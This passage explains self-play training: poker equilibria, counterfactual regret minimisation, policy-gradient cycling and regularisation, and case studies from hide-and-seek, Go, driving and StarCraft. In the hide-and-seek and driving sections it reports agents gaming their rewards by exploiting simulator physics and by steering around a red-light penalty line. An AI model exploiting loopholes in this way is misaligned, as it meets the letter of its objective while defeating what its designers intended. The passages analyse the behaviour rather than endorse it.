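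The opener has more freedom than the responder. Kuhn found that the opener can bet the king with any probability, as long as they bluff with the jack a third as often and adjust their calling rate to match. The opener can therefore play perfectly without ever bluffing, but the responder must sometimes bluff to do so.

The responder's bluffing rate also depends on the size of the bet. With an ante of $a$ and a bet of $b$, the rate is $b/(2a+b)$ as long as the bet is less than twice the ante. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, the responder has nothing to gain from bluffing. With an ante of one chip and a bet of two, for example, a bluff loses three chips against a king and wins one if the opponent folds a queen. Passing loses one chip against either card, so bluffing is no better on average even if the opponent always folds a queen.

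Kuhn's derivation shows that perfect play by the responder includes bluffing, using only the cards, the chips and the requirement that neither player can gain by changing strategy. Kuhn began the paper by noting that people generally thought psychological aspects such as bluffing put poker beyond mathematics. The derivation does not settle whether a bluff that arises this way counts as deception. It does imply that skill lies in bluffing at a rate that suits the stakes. The mere presence of bluffs is weak evidence of skill, since a beginner who bluffs with every jack plays worse than one who never bluffs.

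Kuhn poker also shows the danger of starting some practice games in the middle to save training time. In chess, this does not change which moves are best. But suppose some practice hands in Kuhn poker start just after the responder has bet, with the responder equally likely to hold a jack or a king. Calling with a queen then breaks even while folding loses a chip, so the program learns to call every time, which is wrong in the real game. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, built a game in which midway starts distorted the learned equilibrium in this way. They greatly reduced the problem by adding a marker to the network's input showing which kind of start each game had.

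### Counterfactual regret minimisation

For bigger games, the standard way to compute an equilibrium is *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Pluribus trained with a version of it. *Regret* here is a number. Nebel and Mattmüller, in *Game Theory*, describe it as how much higher a player's payoff would have been with another move. The method has five steps:

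1. In every situation that a player can tell apart, such as "I have a jack and the opener passed", start by giving each action the same probability.
2. Work out the average result of each action there, assuming that both players otherwise keep to their current strategies. Weight each hidden possibility by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to produce it. Ignore the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach this situation. This is the "counterfactual" part.
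3. Subtract the average result of the current strategy from the result of each action. The difference is the action's regret for this round. Add it to a running total.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, choose among the actions equally.
5. After many rounds, use the average of all the strategies played, not the last one.

The table applies these steps to the two open choices in Kuhn poker, with the obvious moves fixed and the opener always passing first. Regrets are in sixths of a chip, which avoids fractions and doesn't affect the probabilities. In these units, bluffing beats passing by $1 - 3y$ and calling beats folding by $3x - 1$.

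| Round | Bluff rate | Call rate | Total: bluff | Total: pass | Total: call | Total: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | −2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | −2.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 | −3.50 | 1.00 |
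| 7 | 80% | 0% | 1.20 | −0.55 | −2.10 | 1.00 |

At first the player with the queen calls too often for bluffing to be profitable, so the bluffs stop. With no bluffs to catch, calling loses chips, so the calls stop too. In rounds 4 to 6 a player with a queen always folds and a player with a jack never bluffs, so each round adds 1 to the total for bluffing. By the end of round 6 that total is 1.00, against 0.25 for passing, so in round 7 the program, using only these running totals of chips, has the responder bluff 1.00/1.25 = 80% of the time.

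The two rates keep swinging, as in fictitious play, but their averages approach one third. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, CFR's average strategy approaches equilibrium at a rate of at least $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Fictitious play has no such general guarantee of speed. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* compared the two methods on phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. After 512 rounds, CFR's average strategy had an exploitability of 0.011 points per game, compared with 0.102 for fictitious play. A variant of CFR that gives less weight to old regrets reached 0.0004.

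CFR in this form needs a table entry for every situation, which rules out games like Stratego. Researchers have replaced the table with neural networks that learn from sampled games, but the most direct of these methods has to scale up the results of rarely sampled lines of play, which makes the training signal very noisy.

### Why policy gradients cycle

Most modern reinforcement learning uses *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions with better-than-average results become more likely. Kuhn poker shows what can go wrong when such a method trains against itself. With the obvious moves fixed, the responder's average winnings per hand are

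$$u(x, y) = \frac{x + y - 3xy}{6}.$$

The responder gains by bluffing more whenever the opener's calling rate $y$ is below one third, and the opener gains by calling more whenever the responder's bluffing rate $x$ is above one third. Suppose both rates start at 50%. Calls increase and bluffs decrease until $x$ falls below one third. Calls then decrease until $y$ also falls below one third, and the responder gains by bluffing more again.

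If both players adjust continuously, the pair of rates circles the equilibrium and never gets closer. A real program adjusts in steps of a fixed size, and each step overshoots slightly. With a step size of 0.2, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles roughly every 140 steps, until one of the rates reaches 0% or 100%.

In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved that under a broad family of learning rules, players' strategies keep returning close to where they began, from almost every starting point. The result applies to two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and an equilibrium that mixes all the available actions, so cycling is not limited to small examples. The players' average strategies over time converge to equilibrium, but averaging many neural networks into one policy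 is difficult, so a designer needs the latest network itself to be good.

### How regularisation damps the cycle

The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which here means penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Perolat and colleagues change the reward. If player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ and the opponent chooses $a_{-i}$, player $i$ receives

$$r_i \;-\; \alpha\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} \;+\; \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})},$$

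where $r_i$ is the ordinary reward, $\pi$ is the current policy, $\rho$ is the reference and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A player who takes an action more often than the reference would pays a fee to the opponent, so the game stays zero-sum. This turns the circle into an inward spiral. The spiral ends at the equilibrium of the altered game, which is not quite that of the original.

The method corrects this by using the policy it has just found as the new reference and starting again. This procedure is called *regularised Nash dynamics*, or R-NaD. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used it to train a Stratego program by repeating three steps: alter the rewards, learn until the policy settles, and replace the reference.

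A simplified version for Kuhn poker uses a penalty of 0.05 times the squared distance between each rate and its reference. Both references start at 50%.

| References used | Bluff rate reached | Call rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 30.8% | 37.2% |
| 30.8% and 37.2% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| 32.5% and 33.0% | 33.4% | 33.2% |

Each replacement of the references makes the distance from equilibrium about five times smaller.

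*Magnetic mirror descent* puts the penalty into the update instead of the reward. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, define the next policy as the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[q_t(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the current value of action $a$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference, the "magnet", which often gives every action equal probability. The last term keeps the new policy close to the previous one, $\pi_t$, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger steps.

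The size of the updates has to suit the strength of the regularisation. In the Kuhn poker example, the penalty makes small steps spiral inwards, but steps larger than about 0.77 still spiral outwards. The theorem that Sokota and D'Orazio's team proved also requires $\eta$ to be small relative to $\alpha$. In the later Stratego work, Sokota and colleagues started with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduced both as the program improved. When they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable and often easy to exploit, and it stopped learning.

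*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) notes that R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet is proven to reach only a *quantal response equilibrium*. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones, so they remain somewhat exploitable.

The proofs also cover a simpler case than the programs researchers train. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that the convergence results apply to strategies written out for the whole game, while large programs choose probabilities move by move. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, narrowed this gap by proving, for the first time for a policy-gradient method, that the best version produced during training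 approaches a regularised equilibrium. This is a weaker guarantee than proving that the last version does.

A uniform magnet, which pulls the policy towards playing every action equally often, also pulls it towards useless actions. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a running average of the network's own past weights. In Kuhn poker this gave lower exploitability than two versions of the uniform magnet. In a lopsided form of rock-paper-scissors it did better only after the researchers added an option to forfeit, which is always the worst choice. They then made players cross a grid to reach the square for rock, paper or scissors, with a forfeit for those who missed. In that game the new method converged within 2 million steps, while one version of the uniform magnet learned nothing for about 7 million and the other remained highly exploitable throughout.

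### Generic methods against specialised ones

For years, researchers assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods were unsuitable for games with hidden information, and they developed neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR instead. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* tested this assumption, starting from the premise that common methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) already do roughly what magnetic mirror descent does. These common methods increase reward, limit the size of each update, and can include an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over many actions.

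The researchers used five games: a form of liar's dice, two versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, and two versions of a 3×3 Hex game with hidden moves. The games have between about 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, yet exploitability can be computed exactly. On each game, they tried seven algorithms with 50 settings each and ran each setting three times, for a total of 5,250 runs across the five games. They then ran the best five settings for each algorithm and game ten more times, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

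The three generic methods (PPO, its relative PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) did best and were about equal. R-NaD and neural fictitious play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The CFR-based method was uncompetitive everywhere, and PSRO, the double-oracle method, was uncompetitive nearly everywhere. On the four board games, at least half the PSRO settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher, where 1 means losing every game to a best response.

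Poor tuning may explain why earlier studies found PPO so weak. The best entropy bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set them between 0 and 0.01 by default. With so little reward for mixing its actions, a program can easily become predictable.

The study's authors acknowledge that it doesn't settle the matter. Four of the five games are similar, the study tested only one variant of each older approach, sometimes out of dozens, and longer training might have changed the ranking. The authors also expected the generic methods to win, so they published their tuning in detail for others to check. Later work is consistent with the study's findings, however. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used policy-gradient self-play successfully in a large real-time strategy game.

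Even the better methods remained some way from equilibrium. On phantom tic-tac-toe, the researchers' version of magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of around 0.14 after 10 million steps, more than ten times that of table-based CFR after 512 rounds. Generic training can produce sound bluffing without special game-theoretic methods, but a program that bluffs well against itself may still have weaknesses that a determined opponent could find.

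### Where the guarantees stop

If one player in a two-player zero-sum game departs from equilibrium, that player can't gain by it, and the other wins whatever the first loses. The players also don't need to choose the same equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, for example, the responder's equilibrium strategy is safe whichever optimal strategy the opener chooses. Both properties can fail in other games.

In one three-player game, each player chooses heads or tails, and anyone who disagrees with the other two pays each of them one point. If everyone chooses at random, they are in equilibrium and average zero. If two of them always choose heads while the third keeps playing the equilibrium strategy, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point per game. The other two gain half a point each. They need not have agreed to do this and may just happen to share a habit.

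In 2013, Duane Szafron, Richard Gibson and Nathan Sturtevant found a family of equilibria for a three-player version of Kuhn poker with four cards. In some of them, the second player to act can shift winnings between the other two without reducing their own expected winnings, and all three remain in equilibrium. Playing an equilibrium strategy in this game therefore doesn't determine a player's expected winnings, even when everyone else plays one too.

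Perolat and colleagues extend their convergence proofs to some games with more than two players, including those in which each player's result is the sum of separate zero-sum contests against each of the others. But reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee safety against opponents who abandon it. Brown and colleagues limit their guarantee to two-player zero-sum games, while noting that related methods have worked in practice with more players.

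When players' interests partly coincide, the guarantee fails even with only two players. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A driver who learned to keep left will crash into one who learned to keep right, though each is following an equilibrium strategy. Self-play can't reveal this problem, because copies of the same program learn the same convention.

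## The order in which strategies appear during training

Game theory describes where self-play might end up, but not what a program learns along the way. Researchers study this learning by saving copies of the program during training and watching how each one plays. These copies show when a behaviour first appeared and what the opponents were doing at the time. If a tactic appears only after opponents' play has made it useful, that is some evidence that the program learned it in response to them.

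An *autocurriculum* is the sequence of new problems that learning agents, each a program controlling one player, create for one another as they adapt. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues explain in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) that this is useful because an opponent about as strong as the learner provides roughly the right difficulty at any skill level. Opponents also add complexity that nobody has to design. In Go, for example, the rules are short and the difficulty comes from the other player.

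### Hide-and-seek

The best-known record of the order in which strategies appear comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

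A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team scored. In each of the remaining 144, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents also lost points for going too far outside the play area, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, without search.

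Six phases followed. The game counts come from the paper and from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

| Games played | New behaviour | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | The scoring itself |
| About 25 million | Hiders barricade themselves in with boxes and walls ("forts") | Chasing |
| About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and climb in | Forts |
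| About 110 million | Hiders push the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | Ramps |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort ("box surfing") | Locked ramps |
| About 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can move | Box surfing |

The order in which the strategies appeared is good evidence that each team changed in response to the other. A seeker has little use for a ramp until there is a fort to climb into, and a hider gains nothing by locking up ramps during preparation time unless seekers climb them. A stricter test would be to freeze one team at an early phase, keep training the other, and check whether the later behaviours still appear.

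For comparison, OpenAI also trained agents in the same kind of world without hiding or seeking, and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved objects around with no apparent direction and built nothing resembling a shelter. A reward for novelty was therefore not enough to produce shelter building, but this doesn't show that competition was necessary, because the comparison changed the reward as well as removing the opponents. A direct reward for building shelters might also have worked.

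The gaps between phases varied widely. Hiders began locking ramps only 10 million games after seekers began climbing them, but box surfing did not appear for another 270 million. By then, the researchers had suspected that the agents had finished developing. A long stretch without new behaviour is therefore weak evidence that training has reached an equilibrium, or that no better strategy exists.

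### What the phases depended on

The same game did not always produce the same sequence. One important factor was the batch size, the amount of recorded play used for each update of the network. OpenAI found that runs with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the fourth phase, in which hiders lock the ramps, within the number of games allowed. Runs with batches of 32,000 or more reached it after roughly the same number of games as each other, but larger batches took much less time. The smaller batches probably failed because they averaged over too few games to distinguish useful actions from lucky ones.

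The strategies that appeared also depended on how much the games varied. The full version changed the room layout and the number of players and objects from game to game. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer of the six phases appeared. In some runs the hiders learned simpler strategies, such as running away while holding a box as a shield. Competition made forts useful, but it did not guarantee that the hiders would learn to build them.

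Some of what training did find came from flaws in the simulation. Box surfing worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the floor, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it could carry itself along. The researchers had not expected this. Packt Hub reproduces OpenAI's list of other cases:

- Hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, in rare cases, unless the reward penalised leaving the play area.
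- Hiders abused the physics of colliding objects to remove ramps from the arena altogether.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

People call using a ramp to climb a wall "tool use" and using one as a catapult an "exploit", but the learning algorithm reinforced both in the same way because both raised the score. "Fort" is also an observer's word, for an arrangement of boxes that keeps seekers from seeing hiders. The word may suggest that the agent has a general idea of shelter that it could apply elsewhere, but game records alone cannot establish that.

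### The transfer tests

Baker and colleagues therefore gave the trained agents five new tasks that used the same kinds of objects and actions. They trained the agents further on each task and compared them with agents that started with random weights and agents that had first trained on the reward for novelty.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
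| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes had to be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

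In the counting task the researchers kept the trained network fixed and trained only an added part that read the answer from its memory.

The shelter task is the most revealing because these agents had trained on hundreds of millions of games in which hiders built shelters around themselves. Yet they learned to build one around a cylinder no faster than agents that had never built anything. If the network had learned something like the general rule that boxes in a ring keep things out, it should have learned the task much faster.

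OpenAI's explanation is that the skills were entangled in the network, which made them hard to adapt with a small amount of extra training. If so, the network may have held reusable knowledge that the tests failed to bring out. But the results are evidence against a general grasp of tools, at least of the kind a person shows by building a sandcastle wall after learning to build a snow fort. The modest gains on three tasks may reflect more basic skills, such as recognising boxes and finding a way around walls. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. Baker said the agents were very far from anything the team would consider intelligent.

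### AlphaGo Zero

Experts could compare AlphaGo Zero's training record with centuries of human play. The program, a forerunner of AlphaZero, began with random moves and learned Go only from games against itself. It combined a neural network with search, as AlphaZero later did. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the 2017 paper by David Silver and colleagues, reports that the program played 4.9 million games in about three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

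A second run of AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that the resulting program won a match 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 and AlphaGo Master's was 4,858, which gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of about 87%.

Silver's team tracked which *joseki*, or standard corner sequences, AlphaGo Zero played during its three-day training run. The program found several that professionals use. At 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner sequence. By 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point on the third line from each edge. Professionals also play this sequence, but AlphaGo Zero later replaced it with a variation that was new to them.

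Early in training, AlphaGo Zero tried to capture as many stones as possible, as human beginners do. It learned only later to lay the groundwork for groups of stones that the opponent could not capture. Joel Leibo of DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that this roughly mirrored the order in which people learn. One exception was the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Beginners usually learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late.

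Observers had to invent labels for strategies such as forts, but people had already named and studied the joseki. The program cannot have copied these sequences, because it was trained without human games. The most likely explanation is that the rules of Go make them good, and that both human play and self-play led to them for that reason.

It is harder to tell why a sequence fell out of use in AlphaGo Zero's training than why a strategy did in hide-and-seek. The two sides in hide-and-seek have different jobs, so an observer can see how one side responds to the other. AlphaGo Zero played both colours with the same network. It may have stopped playing the 3-3 invasion in the usual way because it learned a strong reply, or only because it came to rate another sequence slightly higher. The change also does not prove that it improved, because strategies can cycle without getting better, as in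 rock-paper-scissors. The evidence of improvement comes from its matches against other programs.

Silver's team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse. The team took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", as quoted in Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

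### Wrestling, soccer and capture the flag

Bansal and colleagues gave their agents simulated four-legged or humanoid bodies. The agents had to learn to control their own joints, whereas Go players choose from a list of legal moves. They competed at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks, racing to opposite goals, and blocking a runner. The winner usually received a reward of +1,000 and the loser −1,000.

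Untrained agents fall over long before they can win, so for the first 10–15% of training they also earned points for basics such as standing and moving forward. The researchers then phased those points out. They report that the agents learned to block, duck, tackle and fool their opponents, although the reward didn't specify any of these skills. "Fool" is again an observer's interpretation. A kicker whose movements send the goalkeeper the wrong way scores more goals, so training would reinforce those movements whether or not the network represented what the goalkeeper expected.

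The designers also shaped some of the results directly. They gave the goalkeeper an extra 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for being upright at the end, because these bonuses made the defending look more realistic.

When the four-legged agents in the race trained only against the latest version of their rival, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions kept their rewards much closer and produced more robust policies. An autocurriculum can therefore break down if one side improves too fast for the other to learn from its defeats. Even the successful agents had serious weaknesses, which later researchers exposed by training opponents specifically to beat them.

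*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) studied teamwork in simulated two-on-two soccer, using a population of agents that learned simultaneously. The agents moved at random at first, then all chased the ball, and finally showed signs of cooperating. The reward included simple hints that did not themselves encourage cooperation, and training automatically adjusted the weight of each one.

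Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar population for capture the flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag in a first-person video game. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019) describes agents that learned to defend their base and follow team-mates. Two professional game testers looked for weaknesses in a pair of these agents. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won only a quarter of their games.

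### Driving

Most of these games are zero-sum or nearly so, but drivers' aims are largely compatible, since each wants to get somewhere and none gains from a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. A single network with six million weights controlled every road user, with up to 150 in each simulated world. The full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than 10 days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

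The reward, which the researchers call minimalistic, had nine parts. Cars earned points for reaching their goals, making progress and staying centred in their lanes. They lost points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing, and harsh braking or turning, among other things. The reward also favoured driving in each lane's marked direction, so self-play alone did not determine which side of the road the cars used.

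The weights on most of these parts varied at random from car to car. Some cars were cautious, many would run a red light if it saved enough time, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each car's network received its own weights as input but not those of the other cars, so it had to learn to cope with them without this information. To make the traffic even less predictable, the researchers made some cars brake suddenly for no reason and others temporarily unable to detect the vehicles around them.

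Without any scripted manoeuvres, cars learned to take turns when two lanes merged, sort out gridlock, and turn around in several moves when an accident blocked the road. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million steps of experience (a step is 0.3 seconds of driving by one car), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right-hand side got through. Merging appeared at about 5 billion steps, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed until later. By 100 billion, all the cars got through reliably.

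Every car in this test used the same policy, so the traffic became more skilful as each driver did. Merging improved with experience, but the results do not separate the effect of better surrounding drivers from that of more practice. Another experiment isolated the response to other drivers more clearly by changing only the behaviour of one scripted car in a scene. The policy behaved strategically. It turned left in front of an oncoming car if that car yielded and waited otherwise, and it overtook a car ahead that stopped unexpectedly.

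The researchers also describe the policy as planning over long distances without a planning module. When they put an obstruction 156 metres ahead, the car chose another route. This is impressive for a network without search, but its inputs included the distance to the goal from points along the nearby lanes, which an ordinary route-finding program had calculated in advance. The network therefore had to learn when to abandon the default route, but did not have to learn how to find its way around a city.

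The same policy beat the best previous systems on three public tests without training on any of them. It averaged 94.7 out of 100 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, compared with 88.3 for the previous best. It scored 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. nuPlan and Waymax both start from recordings of real traffic, though a simple driving formula controls the other cars. The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, and it combines progress, collisions and leaving the road.

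In simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, but the policy had never driven a real car and the simulated conditions were much easier. The researchers set every simulated driver to prioritise safety, used ordinary traffic lights and made each driver perceive its own vehicle as 10 cm larger on each side than it was.

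A later attempt to build on this work was less successful. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. On three sets of CARLA routes, their design that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29, 17 and 23, compared with 93, 99 and 92 for Gigaflow's policy. It had also trained on different maps and on 57 years of driving, a tiny fraction of Gigaflow's experience, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

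Some of the policy's failures came from how the reward was defined. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the policy for crossing it. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line and drove through the junction without being penalised. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined.

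Sisask and colleagues also tested whether their cars had learned to give way. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and another on a side road would have collided if both had kept going. The side road had a yield line, but the reward did not take it into account. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road let the other go first. When the researchers hid the lines from the network, the cars behaved the same way in 62 of the 63 scenes. The cars had learned to avoid each other, but there was no sign that they used the line to decide which should go first.

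## Matches against expert humans

Most of the strategies that appeared in training worked against opponents produced by the same training. Expert humans learned their games elsewhere, so beating them is more independent evidence that a strategy is sound. The strength of this evidence depends on the terms of the match, such as the version of the game, how long each side may think, and whether the human gets enough games to find a weakness.

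### AlphaGo and move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, whom Fortune (2016) described as one of the world's top players and the holder of 18 international titles. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

AlphaGo learned partly from human games, unlike its successor AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind described the method in *Nature* in January 2016. The developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players. They improved a copy of it through games against its own earlier versions, then used self-play games to train a value network. Before each move, AlphaGo ran a search similar to AlphaZero's, in which the human-trained network proposed moves and the value network helped evaluate the resulting positions. The program played worse when the improved copy proposed the moves instead, perhaps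 because people consider a wider range of options.

The most famous move of the match was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which was traditionally thought to give the opponent too much territory underneath. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. David Silver of DeepMind later told Wired that the program had put the probability of a human playing the move at one in 10,000.

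At a probability that low, imitation of human play would almost never have produced move 37. AlphaGo's search had to examine the move despite its low probability, and the program's evaluation of what followed had to favour it. Under the search formula given earlier, a low-probability move can go untried for a long time. In the chess example with three moves, if the sacrifice had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.10 and the quiet move were worth 0.1, the search would first try the sacrifice after about a million simulations, though AlphaGo's settings were different.

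Move 37 is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than copy people. It is weaker evidence about self-play, because human games had also shaped the search. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, settled the question about self-play a year later. The match also did not isolate the effect of move 37, since AlphaGo won that game but also won three others without the move. By contrast, players tried TD-Gammon's new backgammon opening in many tournaments.

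In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move, the 78th. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had given it a probability of about one in 10,000, similar to that of the move its search had found in the second game. The search had apparently failed to prepare for Lee's move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made a mistake in its reply at move 79, but that its estimate of its winning chances did not drop until around move 87.

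Spectators were also puzzled by slack-looking moves in which AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead. In an interview with the Go teacher Nate Morse, the game designer Frank Lantz attributes these moves to AlphaGo maximising its chance of winning rather than its margin. A move that loses five points is an improvement if it makes a half-point victory safer. The reward is enough to explain this behaviour in AlphaGo, though a person who played this way might be complacent or merciful.

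### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Video games gave self-play a different kind of test, with long games, hidden information and little time to think. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a copy of the same network and did no search. It trained mostly against its current self and partly against past versions, with extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold.

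In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Both results come from a reduced version of the game, with 17 heroes to choose from instead of more than 100. The public games are better evidence that the program could cope with varied opponents, since two games against one team are a poor test of how it handled unusual strategies.

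DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only the areas near their own units. There are three races, each with different units. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. DeepMind then trained it in a league, which it described in *Nature* in 2019, with three kinds of player:

- *Main agents*, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. They played against themselves, against past players from the whole league, and against players that exposed weaknesses they had once overcome.
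- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents.
- *League exploiters* trained to find strategies that no player in the league could handle.

Main agents met their hardest past opponents most often. If $p$ is the probability that the main agent beats an opponent, DeepMind could give that opponent a weight of $(1-p)^2$. An opponent the main agent beats 20% of the time has a weight of 0.64, and one it beats 80% of the time has a weight of 0.04, so the harder opponent is chosen 16 times as often.

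An exploiter could be useful without being a good all-round player. One that won with a reckless early attack was useful until the main agent learned to stop the attack. DeepMind saved a copy of the exploiter in the league and restarted the exploiter from the network that imitated humans, so that it could look for another weakness. The main agents learned their defences, but researchers had arranged for them to keep meeting opponents designed to beat them.

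An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. Unlike human players, it could see everything its units saw without moving a camera around the map. In January 2019 Komincz won a live rematch against a version that had to use the camera. During the game he found a weakness he could exploit repeatedly. He kept flying a small force to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept bringing its army back to deal with it.

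DeepMind tested the final version anonymously on the game's European server, with limits on its view and on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. This is strong play, but it doesn't prove that the system could beat the best professionals in a long match, particularly if they could prepare for it.

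### Pluribus at the poker table

Bluffing is harder to judge from a few games, because the result of one bluff doesn't show whether it was a good decision. Pluribus's developers therefore tested it over 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, played over 12 days. Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, took turns playing five at a time against one copy of the program. They shared $50,000 according to how well they did. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn that player's habits.

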